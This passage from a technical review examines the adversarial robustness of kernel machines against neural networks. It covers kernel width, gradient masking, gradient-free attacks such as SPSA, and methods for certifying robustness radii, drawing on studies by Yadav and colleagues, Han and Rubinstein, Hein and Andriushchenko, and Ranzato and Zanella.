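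Attacks on tabular data need an extra constraint, because an altered record must still make sense. Yadav and colleagues used an attack that learns such constraints from the data and adjusts the altered records to satisfy them. The table gives the percentage of the altered records that each model still classified correctly at a budget of 0.03.

| Dataset | Fully connected network | Kernel ridge regression | Recursive feature machine (learns features) |
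|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing websites | 38.1 | 36.8 | 56.4 |
| Bank marketing | 80.8 | 85.6 | 66.2 |
| Adult (census records) | 61.3 | 45.4 | 33.7 |

On each of the first two datasets, only one of the two kernel methods beat the network at this budget, and it was a different one each time. Yadav and colleagues still count both datasets as wins for kernel machines. The network was clearly better on the census data. The percentages exclude altered records that broke the constraints, so the models may not have been tested on exactly the same records.

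### Approximating the kernel with random features

Comparing each input with every training point is slow when there are many of them. A random-feature classifier avoids this by replacing the kernel with an average of randomly chosen functions. For the Gaussian kernel these can be cosine waves,

k(x, z) ≈ (1/m) Σ cos(wⱼ · (x − z)),

where each of the m vectors wⱼ has independent Gaussian entries with standard deviation 1/σ. The approximation improves as m grows.

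Yadav and colleagues found that accuracy was low with few features, both with and without an attack. As they added features, the Gaussian version became steadily more robust, and with enough of them it often beat LeNet and the fully connected network. They note that this conflicts with a theoretical analysis by Hassani and Javanmard, in which more random features make a classifier less robust. They suggest that the analysis may make overly pessimistic assumptions about the data.

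A rough calculation shows why robustness needs many features. With 5,000 waves, the error in the similarity of two distant points is typically about 1/√(2m), or 0.01. The gradient multiplies each wave by its vector wⱼ, whose length is about √d/σ. For images with 784 pixels, the error in the gradient is therefore about 0.28/σ long. That is nearly half of the exact kernel's largest gradient, 0.61/σ, and the error persists far from the training point, where the exact gradient is almost zero. Random noise would rarely line up with this error, but an attacker can deliberately change the input in its direction. With 50,000 waves, the error in the gradient falls to about 0.09/σ.

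Even then, the approximation can differ a lot from the exact machine. A Gaussian random-feature classifier with 50,000 features and the cross-entropy loss classified 89.7% of unaltered FashionMNIST images correctly, compared with 87.0% for exact Gaussian logistic regression. Under perturbations of size 8/255, its accuracy fell to 42.9%, while the exact machine's was 72.3%. The remaining error in the gradient may be part of the reason. The random-feature classifier may also have fitted its training data more closely, as its higher accuracy on unaltered images suggests.

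Yadav and colleagues found that gradient masking mostly explains why the Laplace version looks very robust under attacks that use its gradients, so those figures are a poor measure of its real robustness.

### Kernels that learn features

A recursive feature machine starts as ordinary kernel ridge regression. It then computes the gradient of the score at every training point and uses the average to build a matrix M. In the next round, it measures the distance between two inputs after multiplying both by the square root of M, so features with large gradients count for more. Yadav and colleagues allowed up to five rounds.

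Suppose the score changes ten times as fast along one feature as along another, and the two gradients are uncorrelated. The entries of M for these features have a ratio of 100 to 1, and their square roots have a ratio of 10 to 1. In the next round, a change to the first feature counts ten times as much as an equal change to the second. This helps if the first feature distinguishes the classes, but it probably also makes the classifier more sensitive in the directions an attacker would choose.

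The results fit that expectation. On KMNIST and QMNIST, the ordinary kernel machine was more robust than the feature-learning one at all budgets, and on FashionMNIST the two were close. With the Laplace kernel, further rounds of learning reduced robustness. The feature-learning machines were still almost always more robust than the fully connected network, and their accuracy on unaltered images was competitive with LeNet's.

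The trade-off is clearest on SVHN, for a Gaussian kernel with a width of 0.05.

| ε | Fixed kernel | After feature learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.6% | 82.5% |
| 2/255 | 53.9% | 56.6% |
| 4/255 | 46.0% | 36.1% |
| 8/255 | 34.4% | 21.3% |
| 20/255 | 21.3% | 9.8% |

Learning features raised accuracy on unaltered images by 20 percentage points, but the fixed kernel was more robust to perturbations of 4/255 and above. The feature-learning machine, not the fixed kernel, did best in their main SVHN comparison. Choosing models by accuracy on unaltered images can therefore miss more robust ones, as Wang's theoretical argument would predict.

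### Evidence from the neural tangent kernel

Neural networks behave most like kernel machines when they are very wide and learn in very small steps. Training then amounts to regression with a kernel called the neural tangent kernel. Two inputs are similar under this kernel if a small adjustment to the network's weights would change its output for both in the same way. The architecture determines the kernel, so one can compute it before training.

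Tsilivis and Kempe, in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, used this link to attack networks without using their trained weights. They trained wide two-layer networks on MNIST and on CIFAR-10 photographs of cars and planes, and computed perturbations from the kernel alone. On the photographs, these perturbations worked about as well as those computed from the networks. Robust accuracy fell during training and eventually reached 0%.

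In this setting, kernel machines and networks are non-robust in nearly the same way, as Wang found for other kernels. A kernel machine can therefore have no robustness. The result does not directly apply to the Gaussian kernel because the neural tangent kernel, unlike the Gaussian kernel, generally does not fall towards zero with distance.

Tsilivis and Kempe also split the kernel's predictions into a sum of parts, one for each eigenvector of the table of similarities between all pairs of training points. Each eigenvector is a pattern across the training data, and its eigenvalue measures how strongly the kernel expresses that pattern. They tested each part as a classifier on its own, with and without an attack. The parts with the largest eigenvalues tended to be robust, while many of those with smaller eigenvalues predicted the right class without an attack but failed under one.

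The mathematics behind this split also applies to the Gaussian kernel. To fit a pattern of a given size exactly, a function needs a squared RKHS norm proportional to 1/κ, where κ is the pattern's eigenvalue. Fitting a pattern with κ = 0.1 takes a norm about 32 times as large as fitting one with κ = 100, and a function with a large norm can have steep slopes. Gradient descent on the squared error fits a share 1 − exp(−κt) of each pattern after training time t. At t = 0.1, it has fitted more than 99.9% of the pattern with κ = 100 but only 1% of the one with κ = 0.1. Stopping early therefore leaves the fragile patterns mostly unfitted, and a large penalty has a similar effect.

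Early stopping might explain why Gaussian logistic regression did so well on KMNIST. The logistic loss never reaches zero, so gradient descent has no natural end point and the result depends on the step size and the number of steps. The classifier's low accuracy on unaltered images and high robustness are what one would expect if it had fitted only the strong patterns. The eigenvalues of a Gaussian kernel typically shrink much faster than those of a Laplace kernel, so stopping early would filter out more of the Gaussian kernel's weak patterns, which would fit the gap between 73.4% and 12.5%. Yadav and colleagues did not test this explanation, but one could do so by stopping Gaussian ridge regression early, at the same accuracy on unaltered images, and attacking both classifiers.

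Tsilivis and Kempe built kernel machines that kept only the robust parts of the prediction, but none was both usefully accurate and robust. In adversarially trained networks, the kernel changed during training and came to rely more on its strongest patterns. A classifier with a fixed Gaussian kernel cannot adapt in this way.

### Why do the studies disagree?

The two conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because one is mainly about how classifiers fail and the other is about which are more robust. On FashionMNIST at 20/255, the Gaussian SVM keeps 8.3% and LeNet keeps 0.2%, so the SVM is more robust, though few people would call either of them robust.

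The choice of kernel classifier probably matters as well. Wang tested SVMs, and the Gaussian SVM is the weakest kernel machine in both 2026 tables of accuracy by budget. The strongest evidence for kernel machines comes from logistic regression and the Laplace kernel. The kernel width may also differ between the studies. Yadav and colleagues say that Gaussian-kernel classifiers are robust "with proper tuning", and Han and Rubinstein found that carefully making the kernel less smooth can make Gaussian SVMs significantly harder to attack. They also found that SVMs are more secure when the support vectors of different classes are further apart, and they propose a measure similar to the margin that predicts, before any attack, how vulnerable a trained SVM is. Two SVMs with the same kernel can differ widely on such a measure.

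The data may matter even more. Richardson and Weiss (2020), in *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, point out that on some data even the most accurate possible classifier is easy to fool. Suppose two equally common classes have a single feature, normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.01 in the first class and 1 in the second. The best rule assigns values within about 0.03 of zero to the first class and everything else to the second. A change of about 0.03 is then enough to make this rule misclassify a typical example of the first class.

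To separate the effect of the data from that of the training, Richardson and Weiss built 15 artificial datasets of faces and digits for which they could compute the best possible classifier and knew it was robust. They then trained convolutional networks and SVMs on the same images and measured the average ℓ2 change an attack needed to fool each one. The results for telling smiling faces from others were as follows.

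| Classifier | Average change needed |
|---|---|
| Best possible | 3.14 |
| Gaussian SVM | 2.23 |
| Convolutional network | 0.86 |
| Linear SVM | 0.58 |

For these faces, an average change below 1.5 is almost invisible, while one of about 3 clearly alters the image. The networks were accurate but easy to fool on all 15 datasets, and making them wider or deeper or giving them up to a million training images did not help. The Gaussian SVMs were consistently robust with a suitable kernel width. The linear SVM was even easier to fool than the network, which fits Fawzi and colleagues' argument about inflexible classifiers.

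So the same type of classifier does worse than LeNet on KMNIST but clearly better than a convolutional network on these faces. One difference is that Richardson and Weiss designed their datasets so that a robust and accurate classifier exists. They report the same trend on real images, so the design of the artificial data cannot be the only reason.

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri give a theoretical reason to expect the data to matter in *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* They prove that if the classes are well separated, kernel classifiers become as robust and as accurate as possible as the amount of training data grows without limit. Nearest-neighbour classifiers do too, but histograms, which divide the input space into fixed cells, do not. A kernel classifier here usually means one that weights each training point's vote by its similarity to the input, so the theorem may not apply to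 SVMs, which learn their weights. The theorem also gives no estimate of how much data is enough.

Nobody seems to have trained the kernel classifiers from both main studies on the same data and attacked them with the same budgets. For now, the best-supported explanation for the differing results is that Wang and Yadav and colleagues tested different kinds of kernel classifier, which vary widely. On simple greyscale images, some kernel machines are much harder to fool than networks with ordinary training. The Gaussian SVM, the best-known kernel machine, has a much less consistent advantage.

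## How does the kernel's width matter, and can it hide weaknesses from attacks?

In experiments, narrower Gaussian kernels have mostly been harder to attack. Of the two that Fawzi and colleagues tested, the narrower withstood larger deliberately chosen changes to both digits and photographs. Han and Rubinstein found that attacks on Gaussian-kernel SVMs fail more often as the kernel narrows. The weight-based limit on the gradient might lead one to expect the opposite, because it is proportional to √γ, so halving the kernel's width doubles it if the weights stay the same.

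The kernel's width matters partly because training sets new weights for each width. A narrow kernel can also leave an attack without a useful slope to follow, and the attack's failure can then be mistaken for robustness.

### Training adjusts the weights

In this example, the classifier has one training point at 1 and another at −1. Training sets its two weights, which are equal in size and opposite in sign, so that the scores at those points are exactly +1 and −1. The table shows the result for three widths.

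| Width σ | γ | Size of each weight | Steepest slope | Limit from weights | Limit from norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.005 | 50.5 | 1.005 | 6.13 | 1.005 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.16 | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.52 |
| 0.25 | 8 | 1.00 | 2.43 | 4.85 | 5.66 |

With the widest kernel, the two similarities almost cancel, so the weights must be large. The score is still close to a straight line between the training points, and its slope is almost as small as possible for a function that rises by 2 over a distance of 2. With the narrowest kernel, the weights are small, but the score drops steeply on either side of each training point.

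The decision boundary is at 0 in every row, so an input at 1 is always a distance of 1 from an error. Dividing its score by the norm limit gives a guaranteed distance of 0.995 for the widest kernel, 0.66 for the middle one and 0.18 for the narrowest. Going from the widest kernel to the narrowest makes the guarantee more than five times weaker, even though the boundary doesn't move.

### Very wide and very narrow kernels

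Keerthi and Lin (2003), in *Asymptotic Behaviors of Support Vector Machines with Gaussian Kernel*, worked out what happens to an SVM at the two extremes. When σ is much larger than the distances between inputs, the similarity is approximately

k(x, xᵢ) ≈ 1 − (‖x‖² − 2⟨x, xᵢ⟩ + ‖xᵢ‖²)/(2σ²).

In an SVM with a constant b, the weights sum to zero, so the terms 1 and ‖x‖² cancel out of the score. That leaves a constant plus Σ αᵢ⟨x, xᵢ⟩/σ², which is the score of a linear classifier. The weights have to grow in proportion to σ² to keep this sum from vanishing, so the cap C on their size has to grow too. Keerthi and Lin prove that if C grows in proportion to σ², the SVM converges to a linear SVM. If C stays fixed as σ² grows, the SVM eventually assigns every input to the larger class.

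As the kernel widens, the RKHS norm grows in proportion to σ and the factor √(2γ) shrinks in proportion to 1/σ. Their product, the norm limit, approaches the length of the linear classifier's gradient. A very wide Gaussian kernel should therefore be about as easy to fool as a linear one.

At the other extreme, a very narrow kernel makes the similarity between any two different training points almost zero, so each point's score depends almost entirely on its own weight and the offset b. Suppose 60 training points belong to class +1 and 40 to class −1. If C is at least 1.2, Keerthi and Lin's formulas give weights of 0.8 for the larger class and −1.2 for the smaller, with b = 0.2. Every training point then has a score of exactly +1 or −1. Far from all the training points the score is 0.2, which is positive, so the SVM assigns the smaller class only small regions around its own training points.

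In this example, an isolated island has a radius of about 1.9σ. The SVM already misclassifies any new input from the smaller class that falls outside every island. Any other input from that class is within about 1.9σ of a training point, so a small change can move it outside. The islands shrink as σ does, so narrowing the kernel cannot keep making the SVM more robust for both classes.

Without the constant b, the classifier approaches a nearest-neighbour rule as the kernel narrows, giving each input the label of the closest training point. If the closest point is at distance 1 and the next is at 1.1, the closest point's similarity to the input is 1.11 times the next point's at γ = 0.5, 5.4 times at γ = 8 and about 36,000 times at γ = 50. The kernel ridge regression that Yadav and colleagues use approaches this rule because it has no b and its weights all have the same size when the kernel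 is very narrow.

A nearest-neighbour rule can be robust. Suppose a training example is at distance D from the closest example of another class. Any point less than D/2 from the training example is closer to it than to any example of another class, so an attacker who starts at the training example has to move the input at least D/2 to change the predicted label.

### A slope that leads nowhere

The two-point classifier with weights of +1 and −1 has its boundary at 0 whether γ is 0.5 or 8, but its slope at x = 1 falls from 0.27 to 32e⁻³², or about 4 × 10⁻¹³. At γ = 8, an attack that moves the input by the slope times a fixed step size would hardly move it at all. In single-precision arithmetic, which is common on graphics processors, subtracting 4 × 10⁻¹³ from 1 gives exactly 1, so the attack stays at its starting point.

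Many attacks avoid this by taking steps of a fixed length, so that only the direction of the slope matters. From x = 1, such an attack would move left, toward the boundary. But at x = 1.1 the slope for γ = 8 is −1.48, so the score falls to the right and the attack moves that way, away from the boundary. The score then approaches zero without becoming negative. For γ = 0.5, the slope at the same input is +0.13, so the attack moves left and succeeds.

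Han and Rubinstein trained two SVMs on a two-feature dataset, with γ = 100 and γ = 10,000, and both classified every test point correctly. Attacks from two starting points reached the boundary of the SVM with γ = 100. Against the SVM with γ = 10,000, the same attacks moved away from the boundary or needed many more steps. They attribute this to attacks getting trapped in the gap between the classes when the gap is wider than the kernel.

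### When gradient attacks begin to fail

Han and Rubinstein then measured how often gradient attacks succeed at different widths. They used two sets of digits, MNIST and USPS (scanned from envelopes by the US Postal Service), and Spambase, a set of 4,601 emails with 57 features each. An attack counted as successful if it changed the label within 30 steps. More steps would have raised the success rate but made the changes obvious to a person.

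The table gives the percentage of successful attacks on two-class SVMs for MNIST. In each column, the attacker wants the SVM to mistake the first digit for the second.

| γ | Width σ | 1 for 2 | 2 for 1 | 3 for 4 | 4 for 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7.1 | 100 | 94.1 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.025 | 4.5 | 100 | 54.8 | 94.5 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 3.2 | 100 | 17.0 | 53.4 | 82.5 |
| 0.125 | 2.0 | 36.3 | 15.2 | 14.8 | 11.8 |
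| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 12.9 | 5.3 | 1.6 |

All these SVMs classified at least 98.6% of unaltered test images correctly, so ordinary accuracy doesn't reflect the change in attack success. For attacks that change a 1 into a 2, the success rate drops suddenly, from 90.1% at γ = 0.1 to 36.3% at γ = 0.125. Attacks on linear SVMs always succeeded.

The threshold varies with the data. On USPS, attack success rates fell at γ between about 0.003 and 0.06, depending on the digits. On Spambase the decline was slower, and the success rate for making a legitimate email look like spam was still 31.4% at γ = 50 before falling to 9.9% at γ = 100. The threshold presumably depends on how far apart the inputs are, which depends on the number and scale of the features.

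Han and Rubinstein predict vulnerability from the share of support vectors that have a support vector of the other class within 2/√γ, or 2.8 kernel widths. For attacks that try to change a 3 into a 4, raising γ from 0.05 to 0.125 lowers this share from 61.7% to 0.29% and the success rate from 53.4% to 14.8%. The share and the success rate don't always match closely. For changing a 0 into a 1 on USPS at γ = 0.01, the share is 100% but only 25.3% of attacks succeed.

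### An attack that recovers the direction

These results could mean that narrow kernels are robust or that the attack is weak. To find out, Han and Rubinstein built a different attack for SVMs with one score per class. The usual attack lowers the score f₁ of the current class. With a narrow kernel, this may lower the runner-up's score f₂ as well, so the ranking never changes. Their attack lowers the ratio f₁/f₂ instead.

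The two-point example shows why this helps. Treat the similarity to each training point as the score of its class. The ratio is then

k(x, 1)/k(x, −1) = exp(4γx).

Moving left lowers this ratio from every starting point, whatever the width, because dividing one exponential by the other cancels the factor that vanishes with distance. Subtracting one score from the other leaves that factor in place, and the slope of the resulting score had almost vanished at x = 1.

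For ten-class SVMs on MNIST with γ = 0.5, the ordinary attack succeeded about 24% of the time and the ratio attack 100%. The ratio attack also always succeeded at the other tested values of γ, from 0.01 to 10. So on MNIST, the narrow kernel mostly blocked the ordinary attack without removing the errors that the ratio attack found.

The changes were no larger than those needed for a linear classifier. The absolute changes to all the pixels added up to an average of 17.4 to 18.1 for the Gaussian SVMs and 19.3 to 20.9 for linear ones. This comparison is rough because the attack doesn't search for the smallest change, and its step-size rule tends to produce similar totals for different classifiers.

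On USPS, the new attack raised the success rate only from 38.2% to 71.2%. The runner-up's score was always negative, so lowering the ratio did not necessarily bring the two scores together. The attack does not work with two classes, where f₂ is −f₁ and the ratio is always −1, so the two-class results in the table remain ambiguous. Han and Rubinstein did not try a possible alternative, the ratio of the positive to the negative contributions to the score.

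They write in their abstract that reducing the kernel's smoothness increases robustness "to the attack", but they add that they are not suggesting a larger γ makes a classifier robust. Yadav and colleagues omit this qualification when they cite the paper as finding that reduced smoothness substantially increases robustness.

Su and Li also varied the width, using their method of solving equations for the perturbation. They trained SVMs to tell 1s from 8s with six values of γ from 0.00001 to 0.09, and found a successful perturbation for both test images at every value. As γ increased, the perturbation looked more like the digit in the image, which suggests that it worked by erasing the digit. Such perturbations may be large, but Su and Li do not report their lengths.

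### Recognising gradient masking

A classifier exhibits gradient masking when adversarial perturbations exist but its gradients are useless for finding them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine neural-network defences accepted by a leading machine-learning conference that year and found that seven relied on gradient masking. Using attacks designed for each defence, they broke six of these completely and the seventh partially.

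They list five warning signs:

- An attack with a single step does better than one with many steps.
- An attack that does not use the gradient does better than one that does.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some inputs.
- Random sampling finds errors within the budget where the gradient attack finds none.
- A much larger budget barely raises the attack's success rate.

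The input at 1.1 in the two-point example with γ = 8 shows several of these signs. The gradient attack fails even with an unlimited budget, but with a budget of 1.2, about one random sample in 24 falls to the left of 0 and is misclassified. Random sampling would be much less likely to find an error in an image with hundreds of features, so its failure there would be weak evidence of robustness.

Passing all five tests does not rule out masking. Athalye and colleagues warn that the signs may not cover every case. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) objects that researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test.

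### Gradient-free attacks in 2026

Yadav and colleagues checked for the second warning sign with SPSA, an attack that estimates the gradient from the classifier's outputs alone. It adds a tiny random pattern of increases and decreases to all the pixels, subtracts the same pattern from the original image, and compares the loss on the two resulting images. For each estimate, it repeats this with 16 patterns, or 32 for logistic regression. The table compares robust accuracy, in per cent, under the two attacks at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

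| Classifier | Data | Gradient attack | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian SVM | FashionMNIST | 50.7 | 77.3 |
| Gaussian logistic regression | FashionMNIST | 72.3 | 78.5 |
| Laplace ridge regression | FashionMNIST | 66.3 | 78.6 |
| Gaussian random features | FashionMNIST | 42.9 | 49.2 |
| Laplace random features | KMNIST | 84.6 | 30.1 |

Yadav and colleagues found that SPSA was weaker than the gradient attack against every exact kernel machine they tested and against the Gaussian random features, and they conclude that the gradients of these classifiers are not masked. The Laplace random features are the exception. At a budget of 20/255, they classify 81.1% of the images correctly under the gradient attack but only 8.6% under SPSA, which is worse than guessing.

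Yadav and colleagues trace the problem to the random waves that approximate the Laplace kernel. The waves' frequencies are drawn from a heavy-tailed distribution, so a few waves oscillate extremely fast. Such a wave can be very steep yet rise and fall many times within one attack step, so its slope doesn't predict how the step will change the score. SPSA compares points a short distance apart, which can average out some of these oscillations.

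A narrow Gaussian kernel causes the opposite problem, a slope that is smooth but either tiny or pointing the wrong way. SPSA is badly suited to detecting this because it moves each pixel by at most 0.001 to estimate the slope, so it measures almost the same slope as the gradient attack. Starting from x = 1.1 in the two-point example, SPSA would also move right and fail. The SPSA results are therefore good evidence that the Gaussian models don't have misleading ripples, but weak evidence that they don't have flat regions.

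The larger budgets provide better evidence. At 55/255, the gradient attack reduces the Gaussian SVM's accuracy to 0.1% on KMNIST and 0% on FashionMNIST, so it eventually finds errors for almost every image. It could still be missing smaller changes that cause errors. The evidence is weaker for Gaussian logistic regression, which kept 73.4% accuracy on KMNIST at 40/255, because its SPSA results table covers only FashionMNIST and QMNIST.

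An attack could avoid using the slope by starting from a correctly classified image of another class and moving in a straight line towards the original image until the label changes. In the two-point example, this finds the boundary at any width. On images, it would give an upper limit on the distance to an error, which the attacker could lower by trying other starting images.

### Tests of width, smoothness and penalty

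Yadav and colleagues also varied the settings of kernel ridge regression one at a time. With the Laplace kernel and a fixed penalty, smaller widths generally gave higher accuracy under strong attacks, though sometimes lower accuracy on unaltered images. With the Gaussian kernel, the effect of width was less regular and depended more on the dataset. Their results therefore support the summary that a smaller width increases robustness much better for the Laplace kernel than for the Gaussian.

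These tests used only a gradient attack, and a narrower kernel can make such an attack fail. The fixed Gaussian kernel that did well on SVHN had a width of 0.05. If the pixels ran from 0 to 1 without further rescaling, two images at distance 1 would have a similarity of about 10⁻⁸⁷. This result in particular needs to be checked with an attack that does not use gradients.

The test of the Matérn family compared four kernels, from the rough Laplace to the smooth Gaussian, with the same width and penalty. Rougher kernels did better on SVHN, KMNIST and QMNIST, but FashionMNIST showed no clear pattern.

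However, the kernels differ in width even when they have the same σ. At a distance of σ, the similarity is 0.37 for the Laplace kernel, 0.48 and 0.52 for the two in between, and 0.61 for the Gaussian. At 3σ the order is reversed: the similarity is 0.05 for the Laplace kernel and 0.01 for the Gaussian. Because the rougher kernels are narrower at short range and wider at long range, the test does not isolate the effect of smoothness.

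Large ridge penalties helped on the three greyscale image datasets, but not consistently on SVHN. Yadav and colleagues ran these tests with the Laplace kernel, for which the RKHS norm does not limit the gradient, so the results provide little evidence about whether a small norm protects a Gaussian-kernel classifier.

### Is smoothness the explanation?

The evidence does not consistently support smoothness as the main reason for robustness. If it were, wide kernels should be more robust than narrow ones, and the Gaussian kernel should be more robust than the Laplace kernel. Wide kernels did not do better in Fawzi and colleagues' experiment. The Gaussian kernel was not more robust than the Laplace kernel for ridge regression, but Yadav and colleagues found it more robust overall for logistic regression. The reverse claim, that rougher kernels are more robust, is no better supported.

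The position of the boundary fits the results on width better. Fawzi and colleagues measured adversarial distances on the training images. With a nearest-neighbour rule, each of these distances would be at least half the distance to the nearest training image of the other class. For the digits, this minimum averages 0.36. The average adversarial distance for the narrower Gaussian kernel was close to this value, while the average for the wider one was less than half of it.

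For the photographs, the narrower kernel fell far short of the rule's guarantee. An even narrower kernel might have moved the boundary further from the training images, but that would not necessarily help with new photographs, which can lie much closer to the boundary.

Smoothness still affects what one can prove, because a narrow kernel makes the bounds on the gradient loose, even though it may put the boundary in a good place.

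## How large a change can be ruled out by proof?

Attacks can find errors near an input, but only a proof can rule them out within a given distance, called the certified radius. Hein and Andriushchenko presented their 2017 theorem as the first such guarantee for individual inputs and worked out its consequences for the Gaussian kernel.

### The theorem and its proof

Suppose a classifier assigns the input x to class c, and let g(x) = f_c(x) − f_j(x) be its lead over a rival class j. With two classes and a single score, the lead is the size of the score. A change δ to x can switch the decision to j only if it reduces the lead to zero.

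Move from x to x + δ in a straight line. The gradient of the lead gives its rate of change at each point on the way, so

g(x + δ) = g(x) + ∫₀¹ ∇g(x + tδ)·δ dt.

The size of ∇g·δ is at most ‖∇g‖·‖δ‖. If δ is no longer than some distance R, the whole path stays within R of x. Let G(R) be the largest value of ‖∇g‖ in that region. The lead then falls by at most G(R)·‖δ‖, so it stays positive as long as ‖δ‖ is also less than g(x)/G(R).

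The argument covers only changes up to length R, so the certified radius is the smaller of R and g(x)/G(R). Raising R increases the first number and lowers the second, and the best choice is where they meet. With several rival classes, the one with the smallest ratio decides:

certified radius = max over R of min{R, minⱼ gⱼ(x)/Gⱼ(R)}.

The same proof works for an ℓ∞ budget if G(R) measures the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries instead of its length.

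### Nearby slopes and distant ones

In the earlier example with training points at 1 and −1 on a line, dividing the score at x = 1 by the steepest slope anywhere (0.865/1.21) certifies a radius of about 0.71, while the true distance to the boundary is 1. The theorem needs only the steepest slope nearby. A change of length 0.76 can take the input no closer to the boundary than 0.24, where the slope is 1.14, so the certified radius rises to 0.76 (0.865/1.14). This is still less than 1 because the theorem assumes the steepest nearby slope over the whole distance, although the slope at the start is only 0.27.

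The local bound helps more when the input is far from the steepest region. In the earlier image example with σ = 5, the input is at distances 8 and 9 from two training points of opposite weight, and the boundary is 0.85 away. The slope is steepest midway between the training points, at 0.243. Dividing the input's score of 0.080 by this slope certifies a radius of only 0.33. Near the input the slope is less than half that, so the local bound certifies 0.71.

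Hein and Andriushchenko compared the two approaches on neural networks with one hidden layer. The local guarantee was better for every dataset and training method, by a factor of up to eight.

### Pair by pair over the training points

To use the theorem, one has to find G(R), or at least an upper limit on it. For a kernel classifier, the squared length of the gradient is a sum over all pairs of training points. If βᵣ is the difference between the two classes' weights on training point xᵣ, then for the Gaussian kernel

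‖∇g(y)‖² = 4γ² Σᵣ Σₛ βᵣβₛ ⟨y − xᵣ, y − xₛ⟩ k(y, xᵣ) k(y, xₛ).

Each term depends on y in a simple way. Let m be the midpoint between xᵣ and xₛ, and h the distance between them. Then

⟨y − xᵣ, y − xₛ⟩ = ‖y − m‖² − h²/4,

k(y, xᵣ) k(y, xₛ) = exp(−2γ‖y − m‖² − γh²/2).

Both factors depend only on the distance from y to the midpoint. If x is at distance D from the midpoint, then every y within R of x is at a distance between D − R (or zero, if R is larger than D) and D + R. Hein and Andriushchenko use equivalent formulas to find the largest and smallest values of each factor, combine these values into an upper limit for each pair, and add up the limits.

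The limits are safe but loose. The inner product is largest at the far end of the range and the similarities are largest at the near end, so the limit often multiplies two values that never occur at the same input. In the line example with R = 0.62, the training point at −1 is between 1.38 and 2.62 away. Its term can't exceed 0.28, but the formula combines the larger distance with the similarity at the smaller one and gives 1.02. Different pairs also reach their limits at different inputs. Limiting the terms separately also ignores cancellation, even where positive and negative terms would largely cancel at any real input.

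With only two training points, the pairwise formula certifies somewhat less than the exact local slope does: 0.62 compared with 0.76 in the line example, and 0.57 compared with 0.71 in the image example. With 60,000 training points, the formula has 3.6 billion terms, so an average overestimate of one billionth per term adds 3.6 to the squared gradient.

### A gap of 33 times on handwritten digits

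Hein and Andriushchenko tested the bound on MNIST, using all 60,000 training images. Their standard kernel classifier had a Gaussian kernel and the usual RKHS penalty. They sometimes call it an SVM, but they trained it with the cross-entropy loss, so it is a form of kernel logistic regression. They tried kernel widths from about a third of the average distance between an image and its 40 nearest neighbours up to that full distance.

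The certified radius averaged 0.058 in the ℓ2 norm. The attack, which repeatedly treats the classifier as linear and searches for a point on the boundary, needed an average change of 1.91. Spread evenly over 784 pixels, a change of length 0.058 is about half a brightness level per pixel, while 1.91 is about 17 levels. The true average distance to an error is between these two figures, which differ by a factor of 33.

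Hein and Andriushchenko call the term-by-term limit "quite pessimistic" and expected that better bounds were possible. The certified radii for their other two kernel classifiers support this. The average radius was 0.037 without any penalty and 0.045 with a penalty on gradients. The classifier with the gradient penalty therefore had a smaller certified radius than the standard classifier, even though the attack needed larger changes to fool it. A bound this loose is a poor guide to which classifier is more robust. The bound was also so slow to compute that they evaluated it only for the best settings of each method.

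### Bounding the score directly

One can also bound the score directly, without using the gradient. If the input moves by at most R, a training point that was at distance D will be between D − R and D + R away. Using the smallest possible similarity for each training point with a positive weight, and the largest for each one with a negative weight, gives a lower limit on the score. If this limit is positive, no change of length R or less can make the decision negative.

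In the line example this method certifies the full distance of 1, because moving left is the worst change for both training points. In the image example it certifies only 0.5, the value of R at which 8 + R equals 9 − R. The method allows for the input moving directly away from one training point and directly towards the other at the same time, which no single change can do in the image example.

| Method | Line example | Image example |
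|---|---|---|
| RKHS norm | 0.66 | 0.30 |
| Steepest slope anywhere | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| Pairwise limit on nearby slope | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Exact nearby slope | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Each similarity separately | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| True distance | 1.00 | 0.85 |

Since every one of these certified radii is valid, one can compute several for the same input and keep the largest.

### Verifying support vector machines

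Ranzato and Zanella (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines*, developed a more refined way to bound the score and built it into a tool, SAVer. SAVer replaces each pixel with an interval and computes the score on these intervals. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, for example, a pixel with brightness 0.5 becomes the interval from 0.45 to 0.55. If the score's interval lies entirely on one side of zero, the decision cannot change within the budget. To guard against rounding errors, SAVer rounds lower limits down and upper limits up.

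Plain interval arithmetic treats each appearance of a pixel as if it could have a different value. If x is between −1 and 1, then x − x is zero, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −2 to 2. In a kernel classifier, every pixel appears once for each support vector, so the error builds up. Ranzato and Zanella therefore also write each quantity as a constant, plus a multiple of each pixel's deviation, plus one error term for everything nonlinear. Terms that depend on the same pixel can then cancel.

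In a small example with a quadratic kernel and four support vectors, plain intervals put the score between −9.2 and 12.7. This range includes both positive and negative scores, so it does not prove that the decision is safe. The second method puts the score between 0.2 and 3.1, which is entirely positive, so the decision is safe. Neither method is always better, so SAVer runs both and keeps the overlap between their ranges.

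Zanella's shorter paper, also titled *Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines*, gives the exact percentages for a Gaussian-kernel SVM on MNIST.

| ℓ∞ budget | Images with a proof |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.8% |
| 0.03 | 99.2% |
| 0.05 | 93.6% |
| 0.06 | 82.2% |
| 0.07 | 67.8% |
| 0.08 | 48.0% |
| 0.10 | 16.4% |

Each image took about 0.4 seconds to verify. The percentages leave out the roughly 3% of test images that the SVM misclassified without any attack, so the proven robust accuracy at 0.05 is about 91%. The SVM may be vulnerable on the other correctly classified images, or the method may be too loose to prove that it is not.

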